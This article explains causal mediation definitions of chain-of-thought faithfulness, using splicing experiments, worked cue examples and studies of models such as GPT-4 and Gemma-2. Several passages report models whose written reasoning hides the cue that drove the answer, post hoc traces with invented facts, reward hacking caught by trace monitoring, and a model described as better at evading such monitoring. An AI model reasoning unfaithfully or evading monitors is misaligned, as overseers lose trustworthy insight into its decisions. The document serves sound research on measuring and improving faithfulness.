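# Causal mediation definitions of chain-of-thought faithfulness

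## Reasoning text as a variable between question and answer

Many language models write out some reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer a question. A single such text is a trace. Causal mediation definitions of faithfulness treat the trace as a mediator, a variable through which one thing affects another, and count it as faithful to the extent that the question's effect on the answer goes through it. This approach comes from statistics. According to *Challenges in Statistics* (2025), Robins and Greenland in 1992 and Pearl in 2001 formalized mediation analysis within causal inference. A typical problem in that field is to estimate how much of a drug's effect on heart attacks goes through blood pressure.

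For example, a multiple-choice question might ask when a train arrives if it leaves at 14:40 and the journey lasts 95 minutes. The options are (A) 16:05, (B) 16:10, (C) 16:15 and (D) 16:25, and the right answer is C. This version of the question is x0. A second version, x1, only adds one line at the end: "A colleague of mine thinks it's B." An added hint of this kind is called a cue. Anthropic researchers have used the same design, following Turpin and colleagues (2023). They gave a model a hint about the answer, then checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint.

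Suppose that, given x0, the model writes trace c0, "95 minutes is 1 hour 35, so 15:40 plus 35 minutes, which is 16:15," and answers C. Given x1, it writes trace c1, "95 minutes is about an hour and a half, so 16:10," and answers B. The colleague does not appear in c1. Someone who reads only c1 will attribute the mistake to careless rounding. That explanation may be correct but incomplete, since the cue may have led the model to round and the rounding may have led it to B. But the cue might also have produced B whatever the trace contained, and the reader can't tell from c1 which of these happened.

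### Two stages of generation

A language model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and it draws each token from a probability distribution that depends on all the text so far. Cut the output at the point where the reasoning ends and the answer begins, and the process has two stages. With x for the question, c for the trace and y for the answer,

p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) p(y | x, c).

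The model first samples a reasoning trace given the question, then samples an answer given both the question and the trace. *Language Model Cascades* (Dohan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) writes chain of thought in this form, adding a "thought" variable between question and answer. It specifies that a language model computes each factor with the conditioning variables as part of its input. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same factorisation for newer reasoning models. In its template, markers open and close the trace, and the model writes its answer with the question, the markers and the whole trace as input.

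Any joint distribution of two variables can be split this way, but this split is informative because it matches the order in which the model works and because the second factor still includes x. When the model in the example begins its answer, its input contains the finished trace, the departure time, the four options and, in x1, the colleague's opinion. The cue can therefore affect the answer by two routes. It can change the reasoning, which then changes the answer (the indirect route), or it can change the answer without going through the reasoning (the direct route).

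To get the overall chance of an answer, average over the traces the model might have written:

p(y | x) = Σ_c p(c | x) p(y | x, c).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model given x1 writes a trace ending at 16:10 in 60% of runs and a trace ending at 16:15 in the other 40%. It answers B with probability 0.95 after the first kind of trace and 0.20 after the second, so its overall probability of answering B is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.65. A second model has the same mix of traces but answers B with probability 0.65 after either kind. Its overall probability of answering B is also 0.65, but the content of its trace makes no difference to the answer. Answer frequencies alone cannot distinguish the two models, which differ only in how the second factor, p(y | x, c), depends on c.

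Real models have far too many possible traces for anyone to compute the sum. Dohan and colleagues describe common workarounds, such as using one likely trace or sampling several and taking the most common answer. Zhou and colleagues warn against confusing the sum with the probability a model gives an answer without any trace. A model may well perform better or worse when it answers without a trace.

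### The general idea of faithfulness

The everyday notion of faithfulness is older than reasoning models. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe a faithful interpretation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing the interpretation is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other. In their worrying example, a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend would be better off with no explanation than with a plausible one that has little to do with how the program reached that prediction.

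Trace c1 is plausible because people often round that way, but a reader cannot tell whether it is faithful by examining it more closely. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in evaluating its faithfulness, since people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also argue that faithfulness should be measured in degrees. An explanation approximates the process it describes and so loses some information, which means that nearly every method tested will fail a strict yes-or-no standard.

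It is an open question what a model's "reasoning process" is and how anyone would compare it with a text. Mediation definitions address a narrower problem, which is whether the text was part of how the question produced the answer, and how large a part. A reasoning trace can be a cause of the answer because it comes before the answer and forms part of the input to it. Much of the work that Jacovi and Goldberg survey concerns explanations that a separate method derives from a finished prediction, such as a heat map over the input words. These explanations cannot have caused the prediction because they are made after it.

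Other definitions of faithfulness require more than mediation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, includes a causal condition, under which an assertion in the reasoning is irrelevant if reversing it leaves the answer unchanged. But it also requires that the steps be correct by the standards of good reasoning and that they disclose all the relevant causes. If the cue made the difference in the timetable example, c1 fails both of these further requirements, since the rounding is wrong and the colleague isn't mentioned. It could still pass the causal condition, because a trace can transmit the effect of a cue without mentioning the cue, and mediation definitions concern the transmission.

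People who supervise models care about this because they read traces to find out what a model is about to do. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, presents chain-of-thought monitoring as a way to spot harmful intent or flawed reasoning before the model acts. If a process that bypasses the trace determines the answer or action, the monitor is not examining what produced it.

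In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI state that the laboratory already uses such monitoring to detect reward hacking (a model exploiting flaws in how its work is scored) and other misbehavior, both in frontier reasoning models and in agents it deploys internally. They care about faithfulness only as far as it serves monitorability, meaning that a monitor can predict some property of the model's behavior from its reasoning. Their example is a model doing long multiplication that skips writing down 2 × 2 = 4. The trace leaves out part of the computation, but the omission does not hinder a monitor that also has this fact. They add that complete faithfulness is hard or impossible to measure.

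This is a good objection to any definition that requires a trace to list every computation. It is weaker against mediation definitions, which don't require this. A trace that omits the multiplication fact can still carry the whole effect of the question on the answer. The objection does show that being faithful in the mediation sense is separate from being useful to a monitor, and a supervisor presumably wants a trace that is useful.

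In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend investing in chain-of-thought monitoring but concede that it misses some misbehavior. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes that model as better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitoring in some tests.

### The causal graph

A variable, in this setting, is anything that can take different values. The question is a variable with the values x0 and x1. The trace is another and the answer a third. A causal graph shows variables as points and draws an arrow from one to another where the first can affect the second without going through anything else in the drawing. For a model that reasons before it answers, the natural graph has three arrows:

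- question → trace
- trace → answer
- question → answer

*Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024) uses this setup, treating the reasoning steps as the mediator and allowing the problem to affect the output directly. *FACT-E* (2026) omits the direct arrow from question to answer and models the process as a chain from question to trace to answer. Under that graph, the colleague's remark could affect the answer only by changing what the model writes as reasoning.

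Drawing an arrow only allows for an influence, which may be tiny or zero on a given set of questions. Leaving an arrow out is a stronger claim because it rules the influence out. If the model has the question in its input while it answers, nothing in the set-up guarantees that the influence is absent. Some definitions of faithfulness amount to the claim that the third arrow is missing.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, regardless of what would normally determine it. On the graph, this means deleting the arrows into the variable and keeping the arrows out of it. Adding the colleague's line to the timetable question is an intervention on the question. The question has no incoming arrows to delete, and both the trace and the answer can still change. A change of answer after this intervention therefore does not show whether the cue affected the answer directly or through the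 trace. Finding that out requires a separate intervention on the trace.

### Splicing and potential outcomes

In splicing, the experimenter gives the model a question, pastes into its reasoning a trace that the model did not write for that question in that run, closes the reasoning and lets the model answer. In the example, the experimenter could give the model x0, which has no cue, and paste in c1, the trace that rounds to 16:10.

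Splicing removes the first factor of the factorisation and leaves the second unchanged. The experimenter fixes the trace at c1 instead of letting the model draw it from p(c | x0). The model still draws the answer from p(y | x0, c1), as it would if it had written c1 itself. On the graph, splicing removes the arrow from question to trace and keeps both arrows into the answer, so it is an intervention on the trace in the exact sense above.

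Y(x, c) denotes the outcome when the model receives question x with trace c. The outcome can be whether the answer is correct, or the probability of one option, here B. Statisticians call Y(x, c) a potential outcome because it describes what would happen with a given question and trace, even if that pair never occurs. Two questions and two traces give four potential outcomes.

| Potential outcome | Question | Trace | Source |
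|---|---|---|---|
| Y(x0, c0) | no cue | works out 16:15 | ordinary run |
| Y(x1, c1) | cue for B | rounds to 16:10 | ordinary run |
| Y(x0, c1) | no cue | rounds to 16:10 | splicing |
| Y(x1, c0) | cue for B | works out 16:15 | splicing |

The spliced cases provide information that ordinary runs don't. If the model answers B when given x0 and c1, the rounding trace is enough to produce B even when the prompt mentions no colleague. If it answers B when given x1 and c0, the cue overrides a trace that concludes 16:15. Both can be true of the same model, which is one reason the direct and indirect effects need careful definitions.

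In medicine, most potential outcomes cannot be observed. A patient either takes the drug or doesn't, and nobody can give her the drug while holding her blood pressure at what it would have been without it. With a language model, an experimenter can run all four rows on the same weights, as often as the budget allows. Because the model samples its answers, the experimenter needs to run each row repeatedly or read the probability of option B directly.

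Checking whether traces and answers agree cannot replace splicing, because the question is a confounder. It is a common cause of the trace and the answer, so the two can vary together even if neither affects the other. Suppose a model writes the rounding trace and answers B whenever the cue is present, writes the correct trace and answers C whenever it is absent, and would give the same answers if the trace were gibberish. Its traces and answers agree in every ordinary run, but it still answers C when c1 is pasted under x0. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) makes the same point, that a model may reach its decision by a shortcut from the input that merely happens to match the intermediate text.

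Holding the question fixed removes this confounder, and a standard language model has no others. The answer depends only on the text of the question, the text of the trace and fresh randomness, because the model's internal states are a function of the text. So if the model writes different traces on different runs of x1, and answers B more often after some traces than after others, the difference is an effect of the trace. Drug researchers can rarely reason this way, because age, diet and many other factors affect both blood pressure and the heart, and researchers never measure them all.

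## Total, direct and indirect effects

Splicing gives four potential outcomes, and an effect is the difference between two of them. Which two to compare depends on the question. Pearl (2001) illustrates this in *Direct and Indirect Effects* with a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches tend to take aspirin, which may affect the disease or make the drug work better or worse. The drug is the treatment, aspirin intake is the mediator, and recovery is the outcome.

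The total effect measures how much good the drug does in practice, by comparing recovery with and without it while patients take aspirin as they normally would. A doctor deciding whether to encourage or discourage aspirin during treatment needs a controlled direct effect, which compares recovery with and without the drug when every patient takes the same prescribed dose of aspirin. Each aspirin dose has its own controlled direct effect, and the drug may work well with one dose and do nothing with another.

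Now suppose the manufacturer finds a way to get rid of the headaches and wants to know whether the drug will still work. A controlled direct effect doesn't measure this, because it gives every patient the same aspirin dose, and patients will take whatever aspirin they already take for other reasons. The natural direct effect compares recovery with and without the drug while each patient takes the amount of aspirin they would take without the drug. The natural indirect effect is the change in recovery when nobody gets the drug but each patient switches from that amount to the amount they would take on the drug.

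Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a drug that works only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero because it holds aspirin intake at its untreated level of zero, and the drug does nothing without aspirin. The controlled direct effect at a normal dose of aspirin is not zero. If aspirin alone does nothing for the disease, the natural indirect effect is also zero, even though the drug cures the patient.

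### The same effects for a reasoning trace

With a language model, changing the question from x0 to x1 takes the place of giving the drug, and the trace takes the place of the aspirin. The four effects are averages, over the questions in a test set, of these differences:

- total effect: Y(x1, c1) − Y(x0, c0)
- controlled direct effect at trace c: Y(x1, c) − Y(x0, c)
- natural direct effect (NDE): Y(x1, c0) − Y(x0, c0)
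- natural indirect effect (NIE): Y(x0, c1) − Y(x0, c0)

If the treatment is a cue, the natural direct effect (NDE) is how much the cue would change the answer if the model saw it when answering but reasoned as it would have without it. The natural indirect effect (NIE) is how much the cue would change the answer if the model reasoned with it but answered without it.

To measure a controlled direct effect, the experimenter uses the same trace for every question. This works for an empty trace, but not for one written for a particular question, since a calculation about trains makes no sense under a question about chemistry. Natural effects suit a varied test set better because they use the traces the model wrote for each question. With only one question and one trace c0, the natural direct effect (NDE) equals the controlled direct effect at c0.

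### Why there is no controlled indirect effect

Prescribing a trace closes the indirect route, because the trace then stays the same when the question changes. The experimenter can't isolate the indirect route in the same way, by holding a variable fixed. The direct route is a single arrow from question to answer, with no variable on it to hold fixed, and holding the question fixed would also stop the trace from changing. Pearl cites his 2000 book for the earlier view that, for this reason, the indirect effect had no operational meaning.

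Subtracting a controlled direct effect from the total effect does not generally give the indirect effect. Didelez, Dawid and Geneletti (2006) point out in *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* that a controlled direct effect can vary with the value of the mediator even when the treatment has no influence on the mediator. Suppose a model always writes trace c0, with or without the cue, and the cue raises the probability of option B by 0.20 after c0 and by 0.50 after a different trace, c1. The total effect is 0.20. Subtracting the controlled direct effect at c1 gives −0.30, although the true indirect effect is zero because the cue never changes the trace.

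The natural indirect effect avoids this by using two values of the question at once, x1 for the trace and x0 for the answer. Pearl compares it to a law that forbids employers from asking about an applicant's gender. If nothing else reveals the gender, any remaining difference in hiring must come through qualifications. The law cuts only the direct path from gender to the hiring decision, without setting gender or qualifications to a particular value.

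Didelez and colleagues describe a study with the same design. Managers make promotion decisions from the CVs of men and women after researchers have changed the stated sex so that every applicant appears to be male. Each CV still lists the qualifications its owner acquired as a man or as a woman. Pasting c1 under x0 does the same with a model. The trace corresponds to the CV, and the cue corresponds to the applicant's sex, which the researchers hide from the managers.

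### The cue example in numbers

In the timetable example, the colleague's remark and the rounding trace c1 both point to option B. Let the outcome be the probability that the model answers B:

| | Trace c0 (16:15) | Trace c1 (16:10) |
|---|---|---|
| Question x0 (no cue) | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Question x1 (cue for B) | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The four values come from Pearl's *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation* (2014). In that paper, they are a student's chances of passing an exam, depending on whether the student takes a training programme and whether the student does more than three hours of homework a week.

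The total effect is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. The NDE is 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20, and the NIE is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10. These two sum to 0.30, which is only half of the total. The other half is the interaction, the part that appears only when question and trace change together:

0.80 − 0.40 − 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.30.

A model could plausibly behave like this. Without the cue, it usually corrects the rounding when it answers, so c1 makes little difference. With the cue, the trace and the colleague agree, and the model usually gives the answer they support. Changing the trace has an effect of 0.10 in the first row of the table and 0.40 in the second.

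In linear models, direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, which is why people expect them to add up elsewhere. Suppose one unit of treatment raises the mediator by α, one unit of the mediator raises the outcome by γ, and the treatment raises the outcome by β on its own. The direct effect is then β, the indirect effect is αγ, and the total is β + αγ. The effects add up because a unit of the mediator adds γ whatever the treatment is. In a language model, the mediator's effect may depend on the treatment, so the direct and indirect effects might not add up to the total. The size of any such interaction also depends on whether one measures the outcome in probabilities or log-odds.

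### The choice of baseline

An exact sum does exist, but it uses two different baselines. Adding and subtracting Y(x1, c0) gives

Y(x1, c1) − Y(x0, c0) = [Y(x1, c0) − Y(x0, c0)] + [Y(x1, c1) − Y(x1, c0)].

The left bracket is the NDE, 0.20. The right bracket, 0.40, is the effect of changing the trace while the cue stays in the question. Now consider the reverse change, which starts from x1 and removes the cue. Its natural indirect effect keeps the question at x1 and changes the trace from c1 to c0, so it is Y(x1, c0) − Y(x1, c1) = −0.40. This is the right bracket with its sign flipped, and therefore

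total effect = NDE − NIE of the reverse change = 0.20 − (−0.40) = 0.60.

Pearl proved this relation in 2001. In a linear model, reversing a change only reverses the sign of its effects, so the total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects.

Starting from x0, the indirect effect is 0.10, or 17% of the total. Starting from x1, it is 0.40 in magnitude, or 67%. The model and the four probabilities are the same in both cases. Pearl interprets the first figure as the sufficient part of mediation and the second as the necessary part.

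Statisticians have had names for both versions since 1992. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2020) gives the two possible ways to split the total effect, each into one "pure" effect and one "total" effect.

| Name | Comparison | Cue example |
|---|---|---|
| Pure direct effect (Pearl's NDE) | Y(x1, c0) − Y(x0, c0) | 0.20 |
| Total indirect effect | Y(x1, c1) − Y(x1, c0) | 0.40 |
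| Pure indirect effect (Pearl's NIE) | Y(x0, c1) − Y(x0, c0) | 0.10 |
| Total direct effect | Y(x1, c1) − Y(x0, c1) | 0.50 |

The top two rows add up to 0.60, and so do the bottom two. The vocabulary is still in use, for example in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026), which refers to "pure natural" and "total natural" effects.

Didelez and colleagues instead define the natural indirect effect as the total effect minus the NDE, which makes it 0.40 here. Pearl objects that this definition forces the direct and indirect effects to sum to the total, and that the resulting quantity does not describe the same direction of change as the total and direct effects. His point about direction is fair, but the larger figure is also useful because it measures how much a cued run depends on what the cue did to the trace, and cued runs are the ones people worry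 about. Two papers could correctly report natural indirect effects of 0.10 and 0.40 for the same model. The simplest remedy is to publish all four cells, so that readers can calculate any of these effects.

### The objection that history cannot be rerun

Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014) write in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* that epidemiologists often discussed direct and indirect effects before 1986 but had no formal mathematical definitions of them. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, showed that a randomized crossover trial, in which each person goes through both exposure conditions, cannot separate the two effects without special assumptions. Such a trial yields Y(x0, c0) and Y(x1, c1) for the same person, but not Y(x0, c1) or Y(x1, c0). If the exposure and the intermediate variable interact, even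 randomizing both the exposure and an intervention that blocks the intermediate is not enough to separate the effects.

To observe a mixed outcome in the aspirin example, a researcher would have to leave a patient untreated, record how much aspirin she takes, then go back in time and treat her while giving her exactly that amount. Pearl says there is no way to rerun history, and that this problem led researchers to abandon natural effects for nine years.

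An invented example shows why averages over different people can't fill the gap. Suppose nobody in two towns recovers without the drug. Everyone who takes the drug gets a headache and takes aspirin, but half the people in each town would take aspirin even without the drug. In Northtown, the drug cures that half only if they take aspirin, and the other half only if they don't. In Southtown, the reverse is true. If patients on the drug took aspirin only when they would have taken it without the drug, everyone in Northtown would be cured and no one in Southtown would be, so the NDE is 1 in Northtown and 0 in Southtown. But a trial that assigns both drug and aspirin at random gives identical results in both towns, because half of those on the drug recover whether or not they are given aspirin. To tell the towns apart, researchers would need to know whether each treated patient would have taken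 aspirin without the drug.

The usual solution is to assume cross-world independence, which means that among people with the same measured characteristics, a person's mediator under one treatment is unrelated to how that person would respond under the other. *Challenges in Statistics* notes that researchers cannot enforce this assumption by randomization or refute it with data. Naimi et al. (2014) list it among the issues that make natural effects hard to interpret.

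Robins and colleagues show how the assumption could fail unnoticed in a hypothetical study of a drug for river blindness. The drug sometimes provokes an immune reaction that damages the eye, and a clinic offers treatment for the reaction. People who readily accept medical care are more likely to buy the drug on their own, and also more likely to use the clinic. Whether people would buy the drug without a clinic is therefore related to how they would fare with one. Yet an experiment that randomized access to the clinic and the drug would show no sign of confounding.

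An experimenter can rerun a language model with the chain of thought c0 placed after the input x1, because a model with no memory between sessions starts each run in the same state. Robins and colleagues describe such a second experiment on the same human subject as usually impossible, "except in the rare circumstances where a valid cross-over trial is feasible." A patient who has been through one treatment may respond differently to the next.

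They also propose defining these effects without mixed outcomes by splitting the treatment into parts. Suppose that nicotine affects heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and that the other toxins in cigarettes have no effect on blood pressure. An ordinary trial that gave smokers nicotine-free cigarettes would then measure the direct effect of smoking. In medicine, this works only if such a product exists and the assumptions about it are true. The split is easy with a language model because the model reads the question once while it writes the trace and again while it answers. An experimenter can supply x1 at the first stage and x0 at the second. Y(x0, c1) is then the result of an ordinary experiment with two inputs.

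### The mediation formula for sampled traces

So far each question has had a single trace. A model that samples its output writes different traces on different runs, and the effects have to average over them. Write C(x1) for a trace sampled under x1. The NIE needs the average outcome when the model answers x0 with such a trace. Sorting the runs by trace gives

E[Y(x0, C(x1))] = Σ_c p(c | x1) E[Y(x0, c) | C(x1) = c],

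where E stands for an average. The last factor is the average outcome for x0 with trace c, but only over those cases in which the model would have written c under x1. If the randomness in the answer is independent of the randomness in the trace, this restriction makes no difference, and

E[Y(x0, C(x1))] = Σ_c p(c | x1) E[Y(x0, c)].

In words: draw traces under x1, paste each one under x0, and average the outcomes. Subtracting the average for ordinary runs of x0 gives the indirect effect, and the same steps give the direct effect:

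NIE = Σ_c [p(c | x1) − p(c | x0)] E[Y(x0, c)]

NDE = Σ_c p(c | x0) E[Y(x1, c) − Y(x0, c)]

Pearl calls these expressions the mediation formula. The NDE is an average of controlled direct effects, weighted by how often the model writes each trace when the cue is absent.

*Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) explains that the independence condition reduces a mixed outcome to the results of two ordinary experiments, one that sets treatment and mediator together and one that sets only the treatment. For a language model, the first experiment is splicing and the second is sampling traces. The average over a modest sample of traces estimates the sum over all possible traces. Splicing also works for traces that the model would almost never write under x0, for which records of ordinary runs would contain no usable data.

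To see the formula at work, keep the four probabilities from the cue example and suppose that the model writes the rounding trace in 40% of runs without the cue and 75% with it. (Pearl has the same percentages for students who do the extra homework.) The four averages are:

| | Traces sampled under x0 | Traces sampled under x1 |
|---|---|---|
| Question x0 | 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.24 | 0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.275 |
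| Question x1 | 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.56 | 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.70 |

The total effect is 0.46, the NDE is 0.32 and the NIE is 0.035. From the other baseline, the indirect effect is 0.70 − 0.56 = 0.14. The trace therefore accounts for about 8% or about 30% of the total effect, depending on the baseline. All the effects through the trace are smaller than before because the cue now changes the trace in only some of the runs.

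An indirect effect of 0.035 is also hard to measure if the experimenter only records which option the model picks. A standard error of 0.01 would take about 3,800 runs for each of the two averages. If the experimenter reads the probability of B after each trace, about 43 traces per average are enough, because the only remaining noise is the variation between traces.

### Sampling noise and fixed weights

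Didelez and colleagues define the natural direct effect by an intervention that draws the mediator at random from its distribution under the baseline treatment, which avoids claims about what an individual would have done in another world. They insist that the effect is meaningful only if one can say how to carry out that intervention. For people, they find that only rare designs come close, such as placebo trials, where everyone takes a tablet and so has the same expectations unless a noticeable side effect reveals who got the real drug. The intervention is easy for a language model, since sampling a trace and pasting it in is exactly such a draw. *Challenges in Statistics* confirms that randomized versions of the effects do not require cross-world independence.

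In practice, careless sampling can still break the independence of the noise. Computers generate random numbers from a starting value called a seed. If an experimenter samples a trace and then restarts from the same seed to sample the answer, the random number that picked the first word of the trace also picks the answer, so the trace and answer share a cause besides the text. The experimenter can avoid this by using a fresh seed for the answer or by reading the answer's probability directly. A similar problem arises when a system generates several complete responses and keeps the one whose answer scores best, because which trace is kept then depends on the randomness in the answer that followed it. The formula applies to the model's sampling before any such selection.

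The model's weights influence both the trace and the answer, but they don't confound comparisons between runs of the same model. A common cause confounds a comparison only if it varies between the cases compared, and the weights are the same in every run. They determine how large the effects are without biasing the estimates. Pooling runs from several models would introduce confounding because the weights would vary. A model that is good at arithmetic will tend to write correct traces and also to not follow the colleague's suggestion, so in pooled data correct traces would seem to reduce the cue's influence even if no model's answer depended on its trace.

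Pooling different questions would cause the same problem. Pearl handles such differences between people by applying the formula within each group, such as men and women, and then averaging the results. For a language model, each question is its own group, so the experimenter pastes a question's traces only under versions of that question, then averages the effects across questions.

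## Faithfulness as the absence of a direct path

Direct and indirect effects are amounts, and a model can have some of each. The strictest mediation definition allows no direct effect at all. Reasoning is faithful only if the causal graph is a chain, question → trace → answer, with no arrow from question to answer. In terms of the two stages of generation, this means that

p(y | x, c) = p(y | c)

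for every question x and trace c. Once the trace is finished, the question makes no further difference to the answer.

In potential outcomes notation, the condition is Y(x1, c) = Y(x0, c) for every trace c, so every controlled direct effect is zero. The cue example fails it, since with trace c0 the cue raises the probability of B from 0.20 to 0.40. If the condition held, the two rows of that table would be identical, the interaction would be zero, and the indirect effect would equal the total effect from either baseline. A natural direct effect of zero isn't enough to establish a causal chain, since controlled direct effects can still be nonzero, as with Pearl's aspirin patient.

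A model that answers B to every question also satisfies the equation, so faithfulness must also require that the answer changes when the trace changes.

### Four possible structures

*How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four structures by which arrows reach the answer:

- causal chain: only the trace affects the answer
- common cause: the instruction affects both the trace and the answer, but the trace does not affect the answer
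- full connection: the instruction and the trace both affect the answer
- isolation: neither affects the answer

Bao and colleagues associate the causal chain with reasoning and the common cause with explaining. In explaining, the model already has an answer and the trace only justifies it.

To find out which arrows a model uses, they varied the trace with the instruction fixed, then the instruction with the trace fixed. They replaced the model's trace with either a correct worked solution, where the dataset had one, or a corrupted version of the original trace. They corrupted mathematics traces by replacing the numbers with random digits, and logic traces by negating the last third of the statements.

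The experiments changed the instruction in two ways while keeping the problem the same. In the first, GPT-4 reworded the instruction, which might then tell the model to approach the problem as a chef or a detective instead of a maths teacher. The second added a cue such as "I think the correct answer is", followed by a wrong answer.

An arrow counted as present if at least one of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy (p < 0.01) in McNemar's test. This test compares the number of questions that go from right to wrong with the number that go from wrong to right, so it misses answer changes that cancel out and changes from one wrong answer to another.

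The results for GPT-3.5-Turbo on six-digit addition and on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, show two of the structures clearly:

| Condition | Accuracy, addition | Accuracy, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own trace, original instruction | 78.2% | 74.2% |
| Correct worked solution as trace | 76.8% | 100% |
| Corrupted trace | 76.4% | 1.8% |
| Own trace, reworded instruction | 53.2% | 74.2% |
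| Own trace, wrong cue | 22.8% | 74.6% |

When the trace has almost no effect on the answer and the instruction has a large one, the structure is a common cause, in which the instruction influences both the trace and the answer. In GSM8K, the trace has the large effect and the instruction has almost no direct effect, so the structure is a chain from instruction to trace to answer.

### Results by model and task

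Across four models and six tasks, Bao and colleagues found only four chains among 24 combinations:

| Task | Llama2-7B | Llama2-70B | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | common cause | full | common cause | common cause |
| Multiplication | isolation | full | full | chain |
| GSM8K | full | full | chain | chain |
| ProofWriter (logic) | full | full | full | full |
| FOLIO (logic) | common cause | isolation | chain | isolation |
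| LogiQA (logic) | common cause | isolation | full | isolation |

Some of these labels depend on sample size. The wrong cue lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy by 2.5 points on FOLIO, which has 204 questions, and by 1.7 points on ProofWriter, which has 600, but only the ProofWriter drop was statistically significant. Llama2-7B's "isolation" label in multiplication means little because the model started at 0.2% accuracy and could hardly drop further.

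A bigger problem is that these experiments never varied the question, so they can't detect its direct effect on the answer. GPT-4 scored about 69% on FOLIO, where guessing among the three options would score about 33%, so its answers must depend on the question even though the table labels this case "isolation". Bao and colleagues acknowledge that under isolation, the question may determine the answer directly.

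When random digits replaced the numbers in GPT-4's traces on GSM8K, its accuracy fell by only 1.6 points, from 94.8%. The model probably used the numbers in the question instead, which a causal chain rules out because it has no direct path from question to answer. GPT-4 is still classified as a chain on this task because correct solutions improved its accuracy and neither rewording nor cues had a significant effect.

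In six-digit addition, right answers followed wrong traces in 64.8% of cases for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 74.4% for GPT-4. In three-digit multiplication, GPT-3.5-Turbo gave a wrong answer after correct steps 44% of the time, often because it failed to add up the partial products. Such mismatches were most frequent under the common-cause structure, as expected if the answer doesn't come from the trace. Elsewhere, mismatch rates corresponded less closely to the inferred structure. GPT-4's rate was 17.8% in multiplication, where the inferred structure was a chain, but only 6% in ProofWriter, where it was full connection.

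These results are now mainly of historical interest because the two GPT models are versions from June 2023. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) extended the analysis to reasoning models, adding a variable for the thinking they write before their explicit steps. It found that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model for answers that a program can check, moved models closer to the chain as training went on. Instruction tuning, training on human preferences and training on another model's long traces had the opposite effect. Bao and colleagues had found a similar effect of instruction tuning in Mistral-7B, where the average effect of the trace on accuracy fell from 0.204 to 0.179 and that of the instruction rose from 0.111 to 0.156.

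### Beliefs formed before the trace

The common-cause structure suggests that a model sometimes has an answer before it starts writing. *post hoc reasoning in chain of thought*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports evidence of this in Gemma-2 9B. Its author trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the final yes-or-no answer from the model's internal activations just before the trace. On three of four tasks, the best probe scored above 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

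Such an early belief could influence both the trace and the answer, but it can't confound comparisons between runs of x1. It depends only on the question's text, so, like the model's weights, it is the same in all of those runs.

If the belief affects the answer without going through the trace, the route is question → belief → answer, which is the direct arrow with its intermediate step shown. If the belief affects the answer by shaping the trace, it is part of the indirect route.

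The post also changes the belief itself, by adding a probe's weights to the activations to push the model towards the wrong answer. Strong pushes often changed the answer. Of 69 responses on a task about sports, GPT-4 judged that 34 gave answers that didn't follow from the stated facts. In one, the model wrote that Amari Cooper is a football player and that penalty kicks belong to soccer, then concluded that he could plausibly have scored one. In another 31, the model invented facts to fit the answer, such as the claim that getting on base is a common action in football.

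The paper treats the first group as a sign that the belief bypassed the trace and the second as a sign that it went through it. The second inference is weaker, because a belief that produced the false facts and the answer separately would lead to the same text. The pushes also continued while the model wrote its answer. Pasting the invented facts into a run without any push would test whether the facts alone change the answer.

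### Training a model towards the chain

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) adopt the chain as their definition of faithfulness in *CASE* and train models towards it. Ideally, they write, one would train a model with the factorisation

p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) p(y | c),

so that the answer depends on the trace alone. They consider this difficult in natural language because the training data fix the right answer but many different traces are valid. A model forced from the start to answer from the trace alone may learn to write poor traces that just state the answer. They therefore keep the ordinary second factor, p(y | x, c), and try to make x matter less in it.

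Their training data contain four kinds of example:

- a question with a sound trace and the right answer
- the same question with a trace that argues for another answer, and that answer as the target
- the question with a misleading line added ("An MIT professor believes the answer is…"), but with the original trace and answer
- the original trace and answer with the question removed

With c′ and y′ for the alternative trace and answer, x′ for the misleading question and ∅ for the missing one, training minimises the average of

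−log p(c | x) − log p(y | x, c) − log p(y′ | x, c′) − log p(y | x′, c) − log p(y | ∅, c).

Only the first term trains the model to write traces. The other terms train it to answer from whatever trace it has, so it does not learn to write misleading traces.

Language models use attention to draw information from earlier text. In the second part of the method, Wang and colleagues block attention from the answer to the question while the model answers. However, the answer can still draw on the model's internal states at each word of the trace, which the model computed with access to the question. If h stands for these states, the block guarantees p(y | x, h) = p(y | h). This is weaker than p(y | x, c) = p(y | c), because h can contain information about the question that isn't in the text of the trace.

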